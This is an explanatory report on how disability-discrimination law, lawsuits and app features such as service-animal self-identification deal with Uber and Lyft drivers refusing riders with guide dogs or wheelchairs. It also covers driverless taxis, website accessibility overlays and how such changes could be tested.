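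Training and disciplining drivers should reduce refusals, but it may also strengthen the case that Uber controls them. To address this, the 2016 settlement stated that its terms were not evidence that drivers were anything other than contractors. If courts held that Uber was not responsible for refusals, a rider might have to bring a separate claim against each driver, often without knowing the driver's full name.

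#### What the ruling left open

Kim had to assume that the government's allegations were true. She also declined to consider documents Uber had submitted, because she could not yet accept their contents as fact. She therefore did not decide whether any driver refused any of the 17 riders, whether Uber discriminated, or whether it owes money.

The U.S. Department of Justice's case page for *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, updated on March 18, lists nothing after Kim's ruling. There seem to be no public reports of a settlement or trial since then. The case was evidently still active in November, when the department sued Lyft and the U.S. attorney for Northern California promised to devote "all the resources necessary" to that suit, as in "our case against Uber".

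### *United States v. Lyft*

The suit against Lyft, filed on November 9, 2026, in the same federal district, makes many of the same claims. It names 14 riders and seeks $53 million. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US sues Lyft for $53M over drivers turning away riders with disabilities* that some drivers allegedly told riders with service dogs to order Lyft Pet, which adds a $4 fee.

The best-known rider is David Tatel, a blind former federal appeals judge. He says that in 2023 a driver who objected to his guide dog yelled at him and his wife to leave the car. In September 2026, another driver allegedly locked the doors and drove away. Lyft gave Tatel a $10 credit, which he found insulting. James Rath, who is legally blind, also received $10 after complaining about a refusal. Lyft's 2020 settlement over wheelchairs used the same $10 amount.

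Few passengers could explain the law to a driver better than a retired federal judge, so his account suggests that teaching riders their rights won't help much if the driver can simply leave.

Lyft says it has long required drivers to accept service animals and folding wheelchairs, and that those who refuse face consequences including "permanent deactivation". It also says it reminds drivers of the law, lets riders tell drivers about a service animal in advance, and cooperated with the department's review. These policies count in Lyft's favour, but the government mainly claims that Lyft doesn't prevent or remedy the discrimination it knows about. To rebut that claim, Lyft would need to show how often it investigates refusals and what happens to the drivers.

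No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. If Lyft also asks for dismissal, the judge may find Kim's decision persuasive but would not have to follow it.

### Why wheelchair users have lost at trial

Some wheelchairs do not fold, so their users need a vehicle with a ramp or lift, a lowered floor and equipment to secure the chair. Wheelchair users have sued Uber and Lyft for not offering these vehicles in more places. Courts have often let such claims proceed, but the companies won all three trials that the Congressional Research Service found.

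Wheelchair cases differ from service-dog cases because a person in a rigid wheelchair needs a specially converted vehicle, while a blind person with a guide dog can use the ordinary car that has already arrived. The ADA does not require ride-hailing companies to buy converted vehicles, so wheelchair users have to propose a reasonable policy change that would bring more converted vehicles onto the app.

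Harriet Lowell, who uses a motorised scooter in Westchester County, New York, sued Lyft in 2017 with a local disability organisation. Lyft offers wheelchair-accessible rides in only nine cities, and has never started the service anywhere without a legal requirement or a subsidy. The plaintiffs lost after a four-day trial. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result in *Lowell v. Lyft, Inc.* on August 27, 2026.

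The plaintiffs proposed several changes to Lyft's software, such as displaying the accessible option in Westchester and giving wheelchair users priority when matching suitable vehicles. The trial judge accepted that Lyft could add an icon to the app, but found no evidence that it would produce any rides. The plaintiffs also wanted Lyft to ask drivers whether they had accessible vehicles, and to offer bonuses. Their experts said more than 500 drivers with such vehicles already drove into Westchester, but the judge gave the estimate no weight because the data behind it were too poor.

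Lyft had better evidence about supply. In 2020 it messaged more than 26,000 drivers around Philadelphia and Delaware to find people with accessible vehicles. It received fewer than 130 responses, and only one person went on to drive such a vehicle for Lyft. In New York, drivers who rented accessible vehicles through a Lyft programme spent 2% of their time on wheelchair rides. Only about one Lyft ride in 1,000 there requires an accessible vehicle, so drivers mostly go where they can find passengers who don't need one.

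Lyft could have hired a contractor to guarantee accessible vehicles. Such contracts had cost Lyft $40 to $65 an hour per vehicle, and Lyft said Westchester might need as many as 20 contracted drivers to start. Running 20 vehicles at once would cost $800 to $1,300 an hour, whether or not anyone ordered a ride.

The appeals court held that riders must prove that a proposed change would work, but need only make a plausible case that its costs do not clearly exceed its benefits. The company must then prove that the change is unreasonable. The riders' burden is difficult to meet because the company has most of the information about drivers, demand and prices. In another case, the plaintiffs suggested that Lyft try different approaches and see which worked. The court replied that the ADA required "concrete" proposals, not an "iterative process".

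That rule protects companies from paying for repeated experiments that may all fail. But if nobody has offered a service in an area, a trial may be the only good way to find out whether it would work. Lyft's Philadelphia campaign is evidence against simply messaging drivers, but it doesn't show what much larger bonuses would do. The plaintiffs could have strengthened their case with cost figures for Westchester, but they gave the trial judge none.

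These defeats should matter less for the service-dog suits, because a driver who refuses a guide dog breaks an existing duty and the rider doesn't have to design a new service. The government does want some policy changes, such as an exception to Uber's cap on credits, but that exception would obviously help a rider whom Uber denied a refund because of the cap.

### How arbitration keeps claims out of court

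An arbitration clause is a contract term that sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a judge. Companies often combine it with a ban on class actions, so each customer has to bring a separate claim. A rider who accepts such terms when opening an account may give up the right to sue over any ride a driver later refuses.

Arbitration agreements were already an issue in the 2014 case against Uber, because some members of the National Federation of the Blind had signed them. Judge Cousins let the organisation sue anyway because many other members had not. The later settlement covered blind people across the country who travelled with service animals and had used Uber, tried to, or been put off trying. But Uber kept its right to enforce arbitration clauses and class-action bans in other disputes.

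Arbitration can be quicker and less formal than a lawsuit, and an arbitrator can still rule for the rider. But hearings are usually private, and a decision for one person doesn't bind the company in the next person's case. If 100 riders each bring a claim about one refused trip, a single arbitrator might never see all the complaints together. That makes it much harder to show a pattern of refusals.

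Another obstacle is that private plaintiffs can't recover damages under Title III of the ADA, although some state laws allow them. Suing over a single refusal may therefore not be worth the time and legal costs, even if the refusal made someone miss an appointment.

The Justice Department can avoid both problems. It has not signed the riders' contracts, so their arbitration clauses don't prevent it from suing, and it can seek damages for riders who could not easily bring a case themselves. But riders cannot make the department sue. Those who complained to Uber in 2017 waited eight years for the government to sue over refused service dogs, and the court has not yet decided whether Uber discriminated.

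## Product changes meant to close the gaps, and whether they worked

Uber and Lyft have both changed their apps since 2024 to reduce refusals of service dogs, but neither seems to have published figures showing whether refusals fell. The public evidence on these changes is mostly the companies' own descriptions, a few riders' experiences and the allegations in the pending federal suits. The German researchers who tested human correction of captions, by contrast, could compare error rates before and after correction.

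### How self-identification works

Uber launched its self-identification feature across the United States in early February 2025, after a pilot the previous autumn. According to ClickOnDetroit's *Uber launches new feature to support riders with service animals across US* (2025), the company spent two years designing it with advocates and service-animal handlers.

To switch on the feature, a rider opens the app's accessibility settings, completes an eligibility form and selects "I will ride with my service animal". This tells Uber about the animal. The rider can also choose to have the app notify each driver when the driver arrives at the pickup point.

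If the driver tries to cancel at that point, a pop-up warns that refusing a service animal is illegal. Elia (2025), a lawyer on the board of the National Association of Guide Dog Users, a division of the National Federation of the Blind (NFB), reports in *The Why and How of Service Animal Self-ID in Rideshare* that the pop-up appears even if the rider chose not to notify the driver. If the driver cancels anyway, Uber finds another driver and messages the rider to ask whether to investigate.

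The guide-dog users' association had hoped that Uber would file the complaint itself whenever a driver cancelled after seeing the notice, a system its president described in November 2024 (Gallegos, *Uber and Self-Identification*). In the version Uber launched, the rider still has to answer the message. Answering is easier than finding the trip and filling in a form, but a rider who is looking for the next car may ignore the message.

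Lyft was still running a limited pilot in March 2025. When it signed its agreement with the Minnesota Department of Human Rights that October, it certified that drivers would see a similar warning if they tried to cancel on a rider who had disclosed a service animal.

Both warnings appear only when a driver tries to cancel, so a driver who leaves without cancelling never sees them. James Rath alleges that a Lyft driver refused his guide dog at an airport in June 2026 and drove away without cancelling, according to ABC News. Linda MacLeod's Uber driver in Washington also left without cancelling, a month after Uber launched its warning.

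### Why the driver finds out late

Uber originally planned to let drivers see the notice before they accepted a ride. The NFB's president, Mark Riccobono, told Uber in a letter that this would be unlawful even if the rider chose it. Another message in the guide-dog users' discussion, also titled *Uber and Self-Identification*, quotes the letter.

The objection makes sense because drivers can decline ride offers for many reasons, such as a low fare or a long drive to the pickup. A driver who saw "service animal" on the offer could decline it without cancelling a ride, and the rider would never know. Once a driver has accepted, backing out means cancelling, which Uber can investigate.

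That is why the notice should come after acceptance, but Uber waits until the driver arrives. BetaKit's *Helping service animals catch a ride*, an article that Uber sponsored, says Uber chose this timing after feedback from early testers, to prevent biased drivers from cancelling early. A driver who has spent eight minutes getting to the rider also loses more by leaving.

The delay in notifying the driver wastes the rider's time when the driver leaves anyway. If each car takes eight minutes to arrive, two refusals at the kerb use up 16 minutes before a third car sets off. If both drivers had cancelled within a minute of accepting, the rider would have lost about two minutes. This is why Mary Wilson messages drivers in advance, and Uber's feature doesn't replace her message. Elia lists an option to notify the driver immediately after acceptance among the improvements the NFB wants.

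Lyft's feature tells drivers about a service animal in advance, so Lyft and Uber have in effect taken different approaches. Early notice might lead to more refusals but shorter waits. Comparing the two services would help riders choose between them, although differences in their drivers, prices and cities could also affect the results.

### The argument over disclosure

The NFB proposed self-identification because it had lost confidence in the alternatives. Its settlements with both companies had already required clear policies, driver education and complaint procedures, but Elia writes that members' experiences "did not meaningfully improve" over many years. Elia also writes that some drivers said that if they lost access to one app, they would switch to the other.

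Many handlers were already messaging drivers to say they had a service dog, which gave the companies written proof that the driver knew. An automatic notice provides the same proof without the typing. It also lets the company count the trips handlers complete, which the earlier complaint records didn't show.

Some handlers object to disclosing their service animals at all. In its petition *Opposing Uber's and Lyft's Self-Identification Policies for Service Animal Handlers*, the American handlers' group Advocates for Service Animal Partners compares the self-identification feature to the voluntary service-animal registries in Michigan and North Carolina. The group says police there refuse to enforce the states' anti-discrimination laws for handlers who haven't registered. It fears drivers and companies will come to treat handlers who don't self-identify the same way.

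The group also points to Uber Pet, a paid option for riders with pets that Uber launched in 2019. Drivers began telling service-dog handlers to order it, and one spent 20 minutes complaining to the petition's writer, who had not. This is a good reason to watch for similar side effects from self-identification, even though self-identification is free.

Some Canadian handlers have a similar worry, Poctor reports in *Uber Launches New Self-Identification Feature for Service Animal Handlers*, an article for the blindness charity CNIB. They fear that drivers will expect every guide-dog user to disclose, which would lead to more arguments at the kerb. In ABC News' *Disabled Americans rely on rideshare apps but say they still face discrimination*, Lynn Dubinsky, who works for a guide-dog school, called the new features "window dressing" and said they put the burden back on the client.

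The NFB responds that the feature must stay voluntary and that companies must investigate every complaint with the same urgency. Uber promises on its American launch page that riders who don't use the feature can still get help in the app or by phone. In Australia, though, Uber's *Introducing assistance animal self-ID* (2025) offers riders who self-identify "exclusive" access to a 24-hour phone line, while other handlers have to use the app. This is close to what the objectors feared. Uber has no obvious reason to limit the line this way, since a rider who didn't disclose the dog needs help just as much after a refusal.

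Organisations of blind people remain divided. The American Council of the Blind (2024) wrote to Uber in December 2024 with concerns about the proposal, but the council's director welcomed the launched version as "a move in the right direction" that would take time to evaluate. Four months after the launch, the council's affiliate Guide Dog Users, Inc. called on both companies to end their programmes immediately, according to Brown (2025) in *Partnership in Action*.

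The NFB has the better argument for offering the feature, because many handlers were disclosing anyway and others can leave it off. The objectors are right that even a voluntary setting can change how drivers treat people who don't use it.

### What happened after the launch

The Justice Department alleges that Uber introduced self-identification after learning that it was under investigation, and that discrimination continued despite this. Several incidents in the department's complaint happened after the launch, including the refusals that Julie Tamez reports with her new guide dog. Olivia Norman, who is blind, says a driver told her in July that her dog was too big and drove off.

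If true, these accounts are evidence that the launch didn't end refusals. They are little help in judging whether the feature reduces refusals for people who use it, because none of them records whether the rider had switched it on. The National Federation of the Blind summarises the complaint as alleging "little to no effect on denials", which is stronger than the government's wording.

Individual users' accounts of the feature differ. In *Uber Service Animal Self ID Program*, an April 2025 message to other guide-dog users, Orozco (2025) reported three Uber refusals within a couple of weeks of bringing home a new dog in the Washington area, all with the feature switched on. Chris Yoon, who is legally blind and has a guide dog, told BetaKit that refusals had declined sharply for him, but he isn't an independent witness because he is the Uber product manager who helped build the feature. According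 to the same article, handlers' feedback to Uber matches his experience, but "data and insights remain limited".

Uber says it has a "zero-tolerance policy for confirmed service denials", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Sued by DOJ Over Passenger Disability Discrimination* (2025). The policy therefore applies only to denials that Uber confirms. Self-identification could help with this even if it doesn't persuade any drivers to accept the ride, because a record of the notice makes it harder for a driver to deny knowing about the dog. Uber could help check this by publishing the share of complaints it confirmed before and after the feature launched, and how many drivers it removed.

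Every six months, Lyft must give Minnesota monthly figures for how many riders have switched on the feature, how many investigations it opened, and how many ended in a warning, a permanent ban or no action. These reports are confidential. Even if they became public, they would be hard to use as a measure of refusals, because Lyft doesn't have to report how many rides those riders requested. If investigations rose from 20 to 40 a month while the number of riders with the feature on tripled, refusals per ride might have fallen, or those riders might just be travelling less. The state can ask for the underlying data, which might show which explanation is right.

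State officials said the agreement would bring changes to the app and driver training, but Lyft said the measures were already in place, according to *How Alfred the service dog changes the rights of Lyft riders nationwide* (Karnowski, 2026). If Lyft is right, comparing refusals before and after the agreement would miss most of their effect.

### Driver education

In autumn 2024 Uber sent all its drivers an educational video about service animals, according to Disability Scoop's *Uber Adds Option For Riders With Service Animals*. In Canada it also made a training module mandatory. Uber says every current Canadian driver has completed it, while new drivers have 100 days after their 21st trip to do so. A full-time driver making ten trips a day for 70 working days could carry about 700 passengers before having to take it. This delay seems unnecessary, since drivers could watch a short video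 before their first trip.

The completion figure measures whether drivers took the module, not whether they accept dogs. Training is also unlikely to change the mind of a driver like the one in Honolulu who allegedly told Michael May he didn't care if Uber suspended him. Olivia Norman's account suggests even basic points didn't reach everyone. She says that in August 2025, almost a year after the video, a driver objected that she hadn't ordered Uber Pet.

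Some of the handlers who oppose self-identification want better training instead, with proof that drivers have taken part and strict penalties for refusing handlers. The NFB's long experience is a reason not to rely on training alone. But its evidence is also mostly members' reports, and nobody seems to have compared drivers who took a good course with similar drivers who didn't. Uber could do this in Canada, where new drivers have a long deadline to take its training module. It could randomly assign some of them to take the module before their first trip and compare how often each group refused handlers.

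According to Uber's *User guide for riders who are blind or have low vision*, a driver in New Zealand who refuses an assistance animal must get a perfect score on a knowledge check before driving again, and a second refusal may end the driver's access to Uber. This is fair to someone who made an honest mistake. But a driver who already knew the law can pass the test and may not encounter another guide dog for years.

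Lyft gives drivers a similar second chance. Minnesota officials found probable cause to believe that Lyft had violated state law in the case of Tori Andres, a blind student, and mentioned seven drivers. Five were still driving for Lyft when it signed the agreement. Lyft had instructed them on its policy and warned that it would ban them immediately and permanently after one more violation. Lyft also agreed to monitor the five, which could provide a small but useful test of whether warnings keep drivers from refusing another dog.

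Removing drivers may also depend on rules the companies don't control. In June 2026 the National Federation of the Blind (2026) called for public policies that allow companies to deactivate drivers who discriminate.

### Hotlines and ride credits

Uber and Lyft both run phone lines for reporting drivers who refuse riders with service animals. Lyft's is a dedicated service-animal hotline. Disability Rights Advocates' *Lyft Access for Riders with Service Animals* encourages riders to use it because their complaints help lawyers check whether Lyft is keeping its promises. In Canada, handlers asked for more ways to report refusals, and Uber added a toll-free number.

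A phone line helps people who struggle with the app's forms, but only after a driver has refused the ride. An easier way to complain can itself raise the number of complaints, so a better measure of success would be how many callers promptly got another car and how many complaints led to a decision the rider could see.

Ride credits usually compensate riders very little. Jason Ludwig's $15 credit covered at most 1.5% of what his missed flight cost him. The mother of J.E., the seven-year-old whose wheelchair a driver refused, called her $15 credit a "slap on the face". A credit is also worth little to someone who has stopped using the service because of refusals.

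Credits at this level also give a large company little financial reason to prevent refusals. At $25 for each of the 11,295 refusal complaints it received in 2017 and 2018, Uber would have paid about $282,000. Larger payments would create a stronger incentive, but they would also attract more false claims and give the company a reason to reject doubtful ones. A reasonable compromise would be to refund fees and provable losses in full and add a modest credit for the trouble.

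### Automatic review of cancellations

Uber says it monitors driver cancellations for Australian riders who have self-identified, then sends those riders a support message. Lyft can also open investigations without a complaint. Unlike a hotline or a credit, these measures could catch refusals that riders don't report.

Deciding how to respond to a flagged cancellation is difficult. In their petition, handlers ask whether Uber and Lyft will treat cancelling after the notice as evidence of discrimination and remove the driver immediately. Suppose that out of 100 ride requests from handlers, drivers cancel six for ordinary reasons and ten because of the dog. With automatic removal, six of the 16 removed drivers, or about 38%, would be innocent of discrimination.

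A company can narrow down why a driver cancelled without asking the rider to prove anything. It can check whether the driver accepted another ride a minute later, which would be unlikely if the car had a flat tyre. It can also check how often that driver cancels on other passengers at the kerb. A human should review the result before the company bans a driver, and the driver should have a chance to respond.

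Uber Canada's *What to know about Uber, CNIB, and Ride Refusals* acknowledges that tools such as self-identification "do not solve everything". The same is true of all these changes, because they make refusals easier to detect and report, and their effect depends on what the companies do with the reports.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver to object to a guide dog, claim an allergy or falsely report a no-show. An operator that accepts service dogs can apply that policy on every trip. This could be a great improvement for riders like Julie Tamez, whom a driver allegedly shouted at for an entire journey.

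But drivers also help passengers. Jeff Clark, who is blind, asks drivers to identify themselves because he can't tell which car is his. Chris Yoon says drivers have helped him find the vehicle and get out in a safe place. A phone's location can be wrong by several metres, which matters when three cars are waiting in a row or the taxi has stopped across a bicycle lane.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, lets riders sound the car's horn from the app and offers walking directions to the car. Both features are sensible, though the horn is less helpful on a noisy street and useless to many deafblind people. The car also waits for only a limited time. If it leaves while a blind rider is still looking for it, the rider is stranded much as if a driver had refused the ride, and the operator may record the trip as a no-show.

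Some wheelchair users can't ride in a driverless car without help. Kingsley Joseph, a medical physicist who is paraplegic, can transfer himself into an ordinary car and fold his wheelchair, but needs someone to put it in the boot. A driverless car has no one to do this, so the operator would need to send a person or design a vehicle in which Joseph could store the chair himself. Waymo has relied on separate vehicles with human drivers for people who stay in their wheelchairs during the ride, so they still depend on a driver's willingness to help.

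*DOJ Lawsuit Against Uber Explained* (Orlick, 2026), by a lawyer who advises companies on disability law, lists many of these matters as open questions, including where the cars will stop and how they will give instructions to people who can't see or hear. The advantage for guide-dog users is plausible enough that operators should be able to demonstrate it. A low refusal rate alone would not reveal most of the new problems, so operators could also report how often riders with service dogs, other blind riders and sighted riders complete the trips they request, how long each group takes to reach the car, and how many trips end because the rider never found it.

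### Website accessibility overlays

An accessibility overlay is software meant to fix accessibility problems on a website without changing the site's own code. The owner adds a short script, which runs in each visitor's browser and alters the page as it loads. The script may add a toolbar for enlarging text or increasing contrast. Some overlays also use AI to guess what images show and to label buttons and form fields for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people.

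Accessibility overlays appeal to small businesses because they can install one in minutes, while a proper repair may take a developer weeks. But the software often can't tell what a part of the page is for. An overlay might accurately describe a picture as "brown dog on grass" when the picture is the link to a form for reporting a refused ride, so a blind visitor can't find the form. Overlays also can't be relied on to write correct captions for videos, and an overlay on a company's website doesn't repair its phone app.

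Many of the toolbar's features duplicate tools that disabled people already have. A blind person usually has a screen reader set up the way they like it, and a script that changes the page can interfere with it. In a 2021 survey by WebAIM, an American web-accessibility organisation, 72% of respondents with disabilities rated overlays not very or not at all effective. Most respondents worked in accessibility, so they may have been more critical than ordinary users, but also better placed to notice what the software missed.

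In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against accessiBe, one of the best-known sellers. The company had advertised that its AI product, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG, the web accessibility standard. The FTC alleged that this claim was false and that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. An order that became final in April 2025 required accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming that its automated products make websites compliant unless it has evidence.

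The order settled the allegations without a trial. It concerns advertising, so it doesn't ban overlays or decide whether a particular website breaks disability law. But it usefully requires the seller to have proof before making the claim. Previously, a blind customer trying to pay a bill might have been the first person to discover that the product didn't work.

Overlays are much easier to test than ride-hailing features. Researchers could ask blind people to complete the same tasks on several websites, such as booking an appointment, with the overlay on for half of the attempts and off for the rest. If the overlay works, people should finish more tasks, or finish them faster, with it on. An automated scan that finds fewer coding errors would be weaker evidence, since the overlay may have been designed to pass the scan.

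### How to test a change fairly

A test of self-identification should mainly measure the share of service animal handlers' ride requests in which the first matched driver doesn't take them. This measure covers every kind of refusal. It also includes requests that fail for other reasons, which a comparison group can account for. The test should record waiting times separately, because telling drivers about the animal early could increase refusals but still shorten riders' waits.

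Simply comparing riders' cancellation rates before and after they turn the feature on would be misleading. A rider might turn it on after four refusals in a week, and the next week would probably be better even without the feature, because the first was unusually bad. Seasons and driver shortages can also change cancellation rates for everyone.

A comparison group helps with that second problem. Suppose that after a change, the share of failed requests falls from 24% to 18% among handlers and from 10% to 8% among blind riders without dogs. The handlers' rate fell by six percentage points, but two of those probably reflect something that affected both groups, so the best estimate of the change's effect is four points. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers could check using data from several earlier months.

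Random assignment would be better still. Uber's settings already let riders tell the company about a service animal without telling the driver. Among handlers who agree to take part, Uber could randomly choose whose drivers receive the notice, then swap the two groups after two months so that each rider's trips with and without the notice can be compared. A good chance of detecting a drop in the request failure rate from 20% to 15% would require roughly 900 requests under each setting, and somewhat more because one person's trips tend to be similar.

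That experiment would test only the notice, since drivers in both groups could still see the warning when they tried to cancel. To test the whole feature when introducing it somewhere new, Uber could let handlers in every city register but switch on the notices, warnings and follow-up messages in a randomly chosen half of the cities first. It seems to have missed this chance in Australia and New Zealand, where it announced the feature for everyone on one day in December 2025. Making some riders wait for a possible benefit is a real drawback, but a three-month delay would be easier to defend than years of not knowing whether the feature works.

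Someone other than the company should hold the data and publish the results. California already does part of this for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Uber must report requested and completed trips in each census tract, according to its *Advice Letter No. 40A* (2026). One standard in Uber's *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026) combines a minimum completion rate with an increase in completed trips over the previous quarter or the same quarter a year earlier. The completion rate is more informative, since the number of completed trips can grow just because more people request them.

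A regulator could collect similar figures for service-animal handlers, removing names and combining small areas so that nobody could trace any handler's trips. A university could then analyse them using a plan it had published in advance. The company's records would still miss some refusals, so the researchers should also ask a sample of riders to log every ride request for a month, including those that went smoothly.

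The study should include handlers who never switch the feature on. They would have to identify themselves to the researchers, since Uber may not know who they are. If drivers refuse these handlers more often because they expect a notice, as the objectors fear, a study limited to the feature's users would miss those refusals and make the feature look successful.
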